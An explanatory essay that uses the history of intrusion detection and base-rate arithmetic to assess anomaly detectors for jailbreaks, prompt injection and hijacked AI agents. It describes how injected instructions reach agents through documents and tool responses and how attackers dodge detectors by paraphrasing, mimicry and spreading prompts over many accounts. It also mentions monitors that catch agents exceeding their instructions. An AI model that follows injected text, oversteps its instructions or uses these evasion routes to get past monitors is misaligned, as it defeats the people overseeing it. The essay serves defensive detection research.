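# What the history of intrusion detection predicts for anomaly-based detection of attacks on AI systems

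## Signature and anomaly detection, and how they carry over to AI systems

Intrusion detection means monitoring a computer or network for signs that someone is breaking into it or misusing it. It assumes that other defences will sometimes fail. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) argued in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* that programs contain errors and that nobody can formally verify a system that keeps changing, so some attacks will get through and the defender has to look for them in the system's behaviour.

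Since the 1980s there have been two main ways to detect intrusions. Signature detection, which older papers call misuse detection, flags activity that matches a description of a known attack. Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a learned model of normal activity. Researchers are now trying anomaly detection on systems built around large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants. Attacks on these systems usually consist of ordinary language, and the harm lies in what the language means. Older detectors mostly measured the amount, frequency and order of activity. Whether the experience of intrusion detection carries over depends largely on how well such measurements can detect attacks without considering meaning.

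### Three ways to detect an intruder

A signature can be very simple. FortiGuard's *Telnet.Default.Credentials* checks login attempts over telnet, an old remote login protocol, for the common user names and passwords built into some connected devices. Malware such as Mirai scans for open telnet ports and tries these defaults. When the signature matches, the analyst knows at once what has happened. The drawback is that somebody must know the attack beforehand. The project page for UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* says that misuse detection requires the defender to know the vulnerability first, and that vulnerabilities are often subtle and hard to find.

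Anomaly detection doesn't require a description of the attack. Suppose a file server sends about two gigabytes to a backup site every night, and one night sends sixty gigabytes to an address it has never contacted. A monitor with a record of past traffic can flag the transfer without knowing what an intruder did, but it would also flag it if the company had changed its backup provider. Hofmeyr and colleagues describe an early network monitor, NSM, that built statistical profiles of traffic to detect anomalies.

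Specification-based detection replaces the learned model with a written list of what a program may do, and the monitor flags everything else. *Specification-based Techniques* describes lists of valid operations for several network servers, including ftpd, which transfers files, and httpd, which serves web pages. A list for ftpd might allow it to read files in one public directory and write to its own log. The monitor would then flag any attempt to open the password file, even if ftpd had often opened it before. The obstacle is the work of writing and maintaining a list for each program by hand.

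Many systems combine methods, but signatures remained the usual choice on working networks. Anomaly detection has always been attractive because it could detect attacks that nobody has described yet.

### Denning's assumption

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, established the general form of anomaly detection. The model uses audit records, which are log entries of who did what to which file or program, and when. It builds a profile of each user's habits from these records, then compares new records with the profile and reports departures. It measures the number of events, the time between them, and the amount of a resource used, such as processor time, but not the content of documents.

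In one of Denning's simpler tests, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of past values and flags any new value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If the distribution of normal activity stays the same, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that normal values will fall outside that band at most 1/*d*² of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4, that is at most one in sixteen normal values. The guarantee applies only to normal values, so an attack can still fall inside the band.

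The model assumes that exploiting a weakness in a system involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use will reveal the violation. Someone guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins. Someone using a stolen account may log in at an odd hour or from an odd place. These cases are plausible, but the assumption is an empirical claim, and a thief who logs in during the owner's usual hours does not fit it.

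An analyst who receives the alerts also needs most abnormal activity to be malicious, which Denning's assumption does not imply. Hofmeyr and colleagues give a counterexample. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code it has never used before. This behaviour is legal, because the programmer provided for it, but it is not normal, and Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted their detector to flag it as a sign of trouble. Such an alert is useful to a system administrator but is a false alarm for someone hunting intruders.

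### One detector, step by step

The best-known detector of this family monitors system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) modelled it on the immune system, which tells the body's own cells from foreign matter. The detector monitors privileged programs, which have wide powers over the machine, because they do a narrow job and behave more steadily than people do. It uses only the order of the calls and ignores their parameters, so it registers that a program opened a file but not which file.

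This example uses the trace of eight calls from the 1996 paper and a window of three calls. In its normal run, the program calls open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap and close. The call mmap places a file in memory, and getrlimit looks up how much of a resource the program may use. The detector slides the window along one call at a time and stores the six short sequences this produces. In a new run, the fourth call is open instead of mmap.

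| Window | Normal run (stored) | New run | Is the new sequence in the store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, open | no |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, open, open | no |
| 4 | mmap, open, getrlimit | open, open, getrlimit | no |
| 5 | open, getrlimit, mmap | open, getrlimit, mmap | yes |
| 6 | getrlimit, mmap, close | getrlimit, mmap, close | yes |

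Three of the six windows are unfamiliar because each contains the one changed call. The full detector works the same way on longer traces. It scores each window 0 if the store holds an exact match and 1 if not, then adds up the scores over a recent stretch, say the last twenty windows, so that a cluster of unfamiliar sequences stands out from an isolated one. This version became known as stide, for "sequence time-delay embedding".

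The 1996 paper recorded pairs of calls, noting which call may follow which at a distance of one, two or three places, rather than exact sequences. On the altered trace above, this method counts 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. Hofmeyr and colleagues switched to exact sequences in 1998. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, compared the two methods on twelve days of data from a program called named, with a window of six. Exact sequences gave about nine false alarms a day, while the older pairs gave about one every four days. The pairs give fewer false alarms because they accept some sequences that never occurred in training, but for the same reason they miss some attacks. The rate of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how the designer defines "normal", even with the same program and data.

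Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages meant to exercise every normal mode of the program. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries, and in the run they plotted, new patterns all but stopped appearing after about 3,000 calls. The set of normal patterns was therefore small and stable. With a window of six calls, one successful attack on sendmail produced 4.1% mismatches, and another produced between 1.5% and 4.2% depending on the run. A third, which abused an old mail alias called "decode", produced only 0.3%. A fault that involved no attack, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced 1.8%, so any threshold low enough to catch the decode attack would also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold, reported no false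 alarm rate, and called their results preliminary.

They also listed what the method would miss. Privileged programs still behave normally when an intruder uses another person's account or seizes a file just before a program restricts access to it. An attacker who knows the stored sequences can also try to build the attack out of them, which is called a mimicry attack.

Even when an attack differs from normal behavior, a detector may find it only at the right setting. For years, users of stide followed a rule of thumb that the window should be six calls long, and nobody could say why. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, traced the rule to a single recording of the decode attack. The shortest sequence in that recording that did not also occur in normal data was six calls long, so a window of three, as in the table above, would have found nothing.

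### What there is to detect in an AI system

AI systems present a defender with at least three distinct problems, and the available data differ in each.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its safety training or rules forbid. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts jailbreak detectors by whether they examine the user's input before the model runs, the model's internal computations, or the response before the user receives it. The company that runs the model has access to all three, but a business that rents it over the internet normally has access only to the input and the response. In either case, normal activity is whatever people ask chatbots, and there is no reason to expect that to stabilize after a few thousand examples the way sendmail's system calls did.

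In prompt injection, an attacker can reach the model indirectly by hiding instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists channels that an attacker may control, including an email or document awaiting summary, a collection of files that the system searches, and the response of an external tool. The defender can examine the passage and usually knows where it came from. The problem is hard because, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) explains, a language model processes trusted commands and untrusted data in one shared context, while conventional software keeps them apart. An instruction in a document is not suspicious in itself, since recipes and manuals consist mostly of instructions.

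Signature detection also exists for AI systems. Munirathinam describes packs of regular expressions, which are search patterns for phrases that attackers have used before, and stores of old malicious prompts that a system checks for similarity to each new prompt. On three outside benchmarks, the regular expressions caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections that lacked the telltale words. Attackers can easily evade the patterns by paraphrasing, and this kind of weakness was also the argument for anomaly detection in earlier intrusion detection.

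The third problem is anomalous behaviour by an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command shell or an email account. An agent may misbehave because injected text has hijacked it or, as *TraceAegis* (2025) points out, because a user has asked for something outside its intended job, such as an administrative command. The main evidence here is the trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's actions in a session. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) represents each step as a triple: the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, and the observation that came back. For an email tool, these might be "send_email", the address and text of the message, and a confirmation.

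An agent's trajectory is similar to a trace of system calls, and some researchers treat it as one. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) encodes agents' work in four letters, which stand for exploring, executing, planning and verifying, and looks for informative short sequences in 347 recorded runs. Other designs record more than Forrest's did. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tracks whether each argument came from the user's prompt or a retrieved document, and blocks actions that do not fit known legitimate runs. It resembles specification-based detection, except that its list of permitted behaviour is drawn from examples.

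However, the trajectory is an incomplete record. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for agents that write software, again works at the level of system calls. Its evaluation includes attacks through a malicious tool or a poisoned code repository that leave no indicator in the trajectory, so analysing the trajectory alone cannot detect them. The tool's name and arguments look ordinary, but the code it runs is harmful.

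### Shape and content

A shape feature measures form or quantity, such as length, counts, rates or the order of events. A content feature represents what a text, an argument or a response means. The usual example is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

| Data | Shape features | Content features |
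|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt | length, share of unusual characters, perplexity | sentence embedding; another model's judgement of what the prompt asks for |
| A retrieved document or tool response | length, perplexity | embedding of each passage; a classifier's judgement of whether it gives the model orders |
| An agent's session | number of calls, order of tools, length of responses | embeddings of arguments and responses |
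| A Unix program, for comparison | order of system calls | meaning of the parameters, such as which file the program opens |

Some cases are borderline. A tool's name means something to a person, but a detector that treats "send_email" as an arbitrary label, as stide treats "open", uses only the order and identity of calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) counts tool names as metadata, along with response length and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from the exact characters, so two file paths that differ by one letter get unrelated values. Comparing hashes therefore shows that the arguments have changed, but not how.

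Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is the most important borderline case. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The calculation depends on the words, and only a model that has learned some English can do it well, but the result is a single number that measures only surprise. Perplexity belongs with the shape features because a polite request for a cake recipe and a polite request for a poison recipe may have the same perplexity.

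Perplexity filters apply Denning's assumption to prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes this as the assumption that attacks occupy a high-perplexity tail separable from benign traffic. That is reasonable for attacks that contain machine-made gibberish, but doubtful for jailbreaks in fluent prose. The paper notes that the filter's inventors conceded that it fails on prompts written by people.

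Zavrak raises a similar doubt about agents. Network flow detectors reduce raw traffic to records of its structure and flag departures from a baseline. He notes that monitoring tool calls looks much the same, but argues that the analogy breaks down in practice because attacks on tool calls mainly change the content of messages and leave their structure alone. In one of his examples, a compromised server answers a safety check with "false" when the correct answer is "true", which makes the response one character longer. In another, an attacker's file path replaces a legitimate one, and the agent makes the same calls in the same order.

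An anomaly detector in the strict sense learns only from normal behaviour, which is all that Forrest's database held. Many of the detectors that researchers test on agents do not fit this definition. Zavrak, like Abbasi and colleagues, trains classifiers on labelled examples of both attacked and harmless sessions. The results still bear on anomaly detection. If a classifier trained on labelled attacks cannot separate them from harmless work by their shape, a detector that has learned only normal activity from the same measurements is unlikely to do better on those attacks.

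### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of all activity that is an attack, is 10%. The following counts are invented.

| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks (80 of 125, or 64%). The first two rates each use a single column of the table, so adding more harmless sessions of the same kind does not change them. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with the base rate.

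All these figures apply to a single alert threshold. Most detectors score each item and flag those that score above the threshold, so lowering it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Defenders often calibrate the threshold by running the detector on a sample of harmless activity and choosing the value that gives an acceptable false-positive rate.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three attacks score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless items score 8, 3, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. But a defender who can tolerate no false alarms must set the threshold above 8, which catches only one of the three attacks. Akinrele and Gowda therefore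 separate the quality of a detector's ranking from the quality of its decisions, and they warn that a detector with good overall figures may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

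## What arithmetic says about rare attacks and weak signals

In the example of 1,000 sessions above, one session in ten was an attack, and 64% of the alerts were for real attacks. If only one session in a thousand had been an attack, a detector with the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) would have been right in about 1.6% of its alerts.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any base rate *b*. Among *N* items, *bN* are attacks, and the detector flags TPR × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* items are harmless, and the detector flags FPR × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. *N* cancels out of the precision:

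precision = (*b* × TPR) / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

The ratio of real alerts to false ones has a simpler form:

real alerts / false alerts = *b*/(1 − *b*) × TPR/FPR

Here *b*/(1 − *b*) is the odds that an item is an attack before the detector runs. TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a flag multiplies those odds. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, half the alerts will be real only when the likelihood ratio is about 10,000. Since TPR cannot exceed 100%, the detector must flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless items to reach that ratio.

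### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how the rarity of attacks affects detection at a small computer installation. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how common something is overall when they judge how likely it is in a particular case. His first example is a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

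Axelsson's imagined installation has a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes 20 records in a million, or a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson grouped the records in tens, so a day consists of 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. One security officer, who probably has other duties, deals with the alarms.

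| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | about 2% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | about 58% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate has to be around 1 in 100,000 per event. Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only eight percentage points, whereas a hundredfold increase in false positives makes nearly every alarm false. On this argument, an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms rather than by how well it recognises intrusions.

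A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close, including one signature detector and two programs that had learned from the system calls of privileged Unix software. System calls are the narrow, repetitive kind of data on which Forrest and colleagues had built their detector, so the two programs' better results are not surprising.

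Axelsson's figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, and he called his probabilities subjective. A higher guess would not loosen the requirement much, because the tolerable false-positive rate rises only in proportion to the base rate. With twenty intrusions a day, the detector would still have to keep its false-positive rate near 1 in 10,000. He expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

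Axelsson himself raised a more serious objection, about the unit of counting. A thief using a stolen account may leave traces in far more than ten records, and an anomaly detector that monitors the account for weeks has more evidence than a single event provides. Axelsson thought his scenario still described the many attacks that a defender cannot observe for long. He did not claim to have proved that detectors could never meet his standard.

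### The same calculation for prompts and agents

The following numbers are illustrative. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. A detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,089 flagged prompts, 90 are real attacks. Precision is therefore about 0.9%, and a reviewer would read about 112 flagged prompts for each attack found. Catching every attack would raise precision only to about 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise no more than 90 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

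The alerts are still useful because they narrow a million prompts down to about ten thousand that contain 90% of the attacks, and a provider could run a slower, more expensive check on those. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 81 attacks and 100 harmless prompts would remain, for a precision of 45%. In practice, two detectors often flag the same odd but harmless prompts, and when they do, the second check removes far fewer of them.

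Published measurements suggest that the rates in the example are not too pessimistic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, calculates the precision of one trained detector at several base rates. Precision falls from 89% when one text in ten is an injection to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75, a little below the 90 in the example.

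Test results usually don't show this drop because researchers include many attacks in their test sets. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. One of their own detectors, which used the tools an agent called and measurements such as response length, had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. On the test set, where about half the sessions were attacked, those rates give a precision of about 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacked, precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each real one.

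The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sessions the detector is run on. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those that are hard to tell from attacks ("hard negatives"). At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A single false-positive rate, like the one in Axelsson's formula, is therefore an average over very different kinds of harmless sessions.

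Detection based on meaning can have a much higher likelihood ratio than detection based on fixed patterns. *StepShield* (2026) compares monitors for detecting agents that exceed their instructions. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 17. A monitor based on fixed patterns caught 86% and flagged 78%, a ratio of about 1.1. With 8.1% of runs rogue, as in the test set, the judge has a precision of about 60% and the pattern monitor 8.9%, hardly better than choosing runs at random. But if one run in a thousand were rogue, the judge's precision would fall to about 1.7%.

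### How well the measurements separate attacks from normal use

Bayes' rule takes the two error rates as given. The signals a detector measures limit which pairs of rates it can achieve, whatever model it uses.

Suppose a detector measures only the length of a prompt. Whatever model it uses, it ends up dividing all possible lengths into those it flags and those it lets through. The true-positive rate is the probability that an attack has one of the flagged lengths, and the false-positive rate is the same probability for a harmless prompt. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Having a flagged length is one such event, so

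TPR − FPR ≤ total variation distance

The distance is 0 when attacks and harmless prompts have the same distribution of lengths, and 1 when they have no lengths in common. If the distance is 0.3 and the defender accepts 1% false positives, the detector can catch at most 31% of attacks. This limit holds for any set of features and any model that uses them, from a simple threshold to a large neural network.

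*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives this bound for the related problem of telling machine-written text from human writing. The corresponding ceiling on AUROC is 1/2 + *v* − *v*²/2 for a distance *v*, or about 0.76 at a distance of 0.3. Helman and Liepins proved a version of the limit for intrusion detection thirty years earlier, in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (1993). They treated normal use and misuse as two random processes and showed that the difference between the two distributions bounds a detector's accuracy. They also noted that real detectors can fall far below the bound.

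An invented distribution of prompt lengths shows how far.

| Length | Share of harmless prompts | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% |
| Long | 10% | 40% |

The distance is 0.3, the difference between the share of attacks that are long prompts (40%) and the share of harmless prompts that are long (10%). Flagging every long prompt would catch 40% of attacks, but with a false positive rate of 10%. To lower that rate to 1%, the defender could flag one long prompt in ten at random, but this would catch only 4% of attacks, well short of the 31% that the limit allows. No detector that uses these three categories can have a likelihood ratio above 4, because long prompts are only four times as common among attacks as among harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, such a detector's precision cannot exceed about 0.04%.

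Suppose instead that 30% of attacks contain machine-made gibberish that no harmless user types, and that the other 70% have the same shape as ordinary prompts. The distance is again 0.3, but a filter for gibberish catches 30% of attacks with no false alarms. So a shape feature can be useful against rare attacks even if it misses most of them, as long as harmless users almost never produce the shape it flags. A perplexity filter may meet that condition for gibberish.

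Additional measurements can increase the distance between attacks and harmless prompts, which a more elaborate model of the same measurements cannot do. Length and perplexity are calculated from the text and discard most of it, so the full text separates the two groups at least as well as those measurements do. This is the mathematical case for content features. Even the full text may not separate attacks from harmless prompts completely, since a pharmacist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose.

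Axelsson remarked in 1999 that a defender who knew how each feature was distributed, in normal operation and under attack, could predict a detector's effectiveness almost exactly. Nobody knows these distributions for real traffic. Helman and Liepins also assumed that the processes generating normal and attack activity stay the same over time, but attackers deliberately violate this assumption when they mimic normal activity.

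### Adding up weak signals

Defenders can best address both limits by considering more than one prompt before deciding. A weak signal may become strong evidence if the same user keeps producing it.

Operations researchers applied this idea to intrusion alerts years before anyone tried it on chatbots. Ögüt, Çavuşoğlu and Raghunathan (2008) began *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* with the base-rate problem. Hackers are so rare among users that a user who sets off an alert may still be more likely innocent than guilty. Acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. They proposed a waiting-time policy, which specifies how long to wait after an alert before acting on it. They derived the optimal waiting time by dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty. Because the optimal policy was hard to implement,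 they also derived a simpler "myopic" one, which did better in simulations than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alerts.

Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account that may belong to a bot. One post may reveal little, but with *n* independent posts the total variation distance between the two possible sources approaches 1 exponentially as *n* grows, unless the sources are identical. The number of posts their formula requires grows with 1/*v*², where *v* is the distance for a single post, so halving *v* means collecting about four times as many posts.

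In an invented example, every user sends 100 prompts. The detector has a 1% chance of flagging each prompt from a harmless user and a 10% chance of flagging each prompt from an attacker. The provider investigates any user who reaches a certain number of flags. The last column assumes that one user in 10,000 is an attacker.

| Flags needed | Attackers caught | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
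| 5 | about 98% | about 0.34% | about 3% |
| 8 | about 79% | about 1 in 120,000 | about 91% |
| 10 | about 55% | about 1 in 13 million | over 99% |

With five flags, the provider catches nearly every attacker, but most of the users it investigates are still harmless. With eight, it meets a standard close to Axelsson's, even though its detector misses nine attack prompts in ten. If these assumptions held, a feature as crude as length could be good enough.

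Port scan detection is a working example of combining weak signals. In a port scan, an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find computers to break into. Most of these connection attempts fail because the scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) assumes that 80% of a harmless visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure then multiplies the evidence for a scan by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each success divides it by 4. To catch 99% of scanners with 1% false positives, the detector raises an alarm when the product reaches 99. Three failures in a row give 64 and four give 256, so detection takes at least four attempts and should take 5.4 on average.

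They tested the method on a day's traffic from each of two research laboratories. It caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing monitor had found. It wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless computers at the larger laboratory, close to the 1% they had allowed for, and none of 96 at the smaller one. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers had decided which unidentified computers were harmless by their share of failed connections, which is also what the method measures. Still, the test shows that a measurement of form alone can work well when each observation is informative and attackers have to make many attempts.

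### When errors are not independent

The table above multiplies probabilities, which assumes that every harmless user has the same 1% chance of being flagged on every prompt, whatever happened on earlier ones. Real users differ, and they keep doing the same kind of work.

Suppose the 1% false-positive rate per prompt is an average across users. The detector never flags 96% of harmless users, but it flags a quarter of the prompts from the other 4%, who might be security researchers, novelists writing about crime, or people who write in an unusual mixture of languages. Over 100 prompts, almost all of these unusual users collect ten or more flags. Among 10,000 users, the provider would investigate about 400 harmless people to find at most one attacker. Requiring more flags before investigating doesn't help, because these users produce more flags than the attacker does. Waiting for more prompts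 doesn't help either, because it only confirms that their work looks odd.

A false-alarm rate of a quarter is plausible. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of monitoring systems for language models, found that every dedicated jailbreak detector it tested flagged more than 25% of harmless prompts written in the form of a jailbreak. In the port-scan data, too, harmless activity was flagged because it resembled an attack. Of the 33 computers that Jung and colleagues wrongly flagged at the larger laboratory, 29 were web crawlers or proxies. Their connections often fail in normal use, because crawlers follow dead links while indexing pages for a search engine and proxies pass on requests for many users.

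Chakraborty and colleagues extended their formula to dependent samples, such as sentences on the same topic. Detection then requires more samples, and the increase grows with the size of each related group and the strength of the dependence. The extension still assumes that two kinds of source, human and machine, consistently differ. That assumption fails when a lawful user always looks more suspicious than an attacker, and no number of samples can solve the problem. The provider would have to compare such users with their own past or with others in the same occupation, or consider what they are asking for.

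Accumulation also works only if the defender knows which prompts belong together. An attacker who spreads 100 prompts evenly over 25 accounts sends four from each, so no account can reach five flags. Jung and colleagues counted connections separately for each internet address and did not try to detect scans spread over several addresses. They also noted that a scanner alternating between live and dead addresses would never set off their alarm, since each success would cancel a failure.

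Companies that copy AI models already use both methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and train other models on the responses. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these prompts with unrelated requests from other customers. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but the pattern became clear when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through evidence such as internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, none of which depends on what the prompts mean.

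Linking accounts can restore the advantage of having many observations only against an attacker who must act many times. Copying a model takes many responses, and finding a vulnerable computer takes many connection attempts. But someone who has developed a working jailbreak on another copy of the model may need to send it only once.

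## What happened when anomaly detectors were put to work on networks

By 2010, researchers had been developing anomaly detectors for more than twenty years, but few network operators used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They found that operators relied almost exclusively on signature detection, mostly on systems that search traffic for byte sequences from known attacks. A year earlier, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues had reported in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009) that few commercial products used anomaly detection and that practitioners considered it immature, even though researchers were reporting detectors that caught 98% of attacks with 1% false alarms.

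The gap between research and practice has persisted. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, report that only a fraction of the teams monitoring real networks used machine learning in the early 2020s, even counting classifiers trained on known attacks. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, still describes signature systems such as Snort and Suricata as common. *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (2026) cites published accuracies of 98% and more and describes a critical gap between those results and practical use. None of the three includes a count of installations, so the exact share of learned detection in security operations today is uncertain.

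### Sommer and Paxson's explanation

Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding similarities than at finding novelties. An online shop recommends books by looking for customers with similar purchases. A program that reads handwriting has seen thousands of examples of every letter and picks the closest match. An anomaly detector has examples of only one category, normal activity, and must assign everything else to a category it has never seen. This works only if the examples cover all normal activity, which is the "closed world" of the paper's title. No sample of network traffic covers it all. They concluded that machine learning is better suited to detecting variants of known attacks than to detecting new ones, although the prospect of detecting new attacks was what had made anomaly detection attractive.

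Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, and a spelling checker can correct a letter that text-recognition software misreads. A false alarm about an intruder takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intruder can do serious damage. Because attacks are as rare as Axelsson assumed, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce enough false alarms to fill the analyst's day.

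Their third difficulty was the semantic gap, the distance between knowing that activity is unusual and knowing that it is an attack and how to respond. A detector might report that a computer contacted forty new addresses in an hour. The cause could be a worm or a newly installed program, and the right response may depend on local rules, since one organisation forbids file-sharing software that another allows. The port-scan detector of Jung, Paxson and colleagues has a much smaller gap. Its alarm means that a computer keeps trying addresses that don't respond, and an operator can block that computer.

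Normal traffic is also more varied than outsiders expect. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can all swing widely within seconds or hours without an attack. A detector has to tolerate these swings to avoid constant false alarms, but that tolerance can let attacks through.

Finally, researchers had little sound data for testing their detectors. Real traffic contains passwords and private messages, so its owners rarely share it. Sommer and Paxson thought a sound evaluation could be harder to design than the detector itself. Goldschmidt and Chudá, who reviewed 89 public datasets fifteen years later, found that most of these difficulties persist because they come from the nature of networks and of security work. They think the main problem now is that researchers don't know about the many existing datasets or handle them badly, rather than a shortage of datasets.

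### How test data misled researchers

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large comparisons of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It simulated both the normal traffic and the attacks to protect privacy. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes launching more than 200 attacks of 58 types against a test bed that imitated a government site with hundreds of users. Two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*). The four best systems caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were meant to detect, at no more than ten false alarms a day.

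The false-alarm figure depends on how realistic the normal traffic is. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, found no evidence that the organisers had checked whether detectors would raise as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a steady stream of odd but harmless packets, known to network researchers as "crud", and nothing in the published record suggested that the simulation included it. The simulated traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days McHugh examined, compared with about 500 for a single university building with roughly 100 workstations. Since false alarms should rise with traffic, ten a day in the simulation could mean many more on a busy network.

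McHugh also questioned the attacks. In the 1998 data, attempts to gain an administrator's powers outnumbered probes, which look for weaknesses, by 114 to 64, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks. Most attacks in the test phase targeted a handful of machines, so a developer could have cut false alarms by ignoring the others. McHugh accused nobody of doing this. He allowed that an artificial test might still give valid results, but complained that the organisers had not shown that theirs did.

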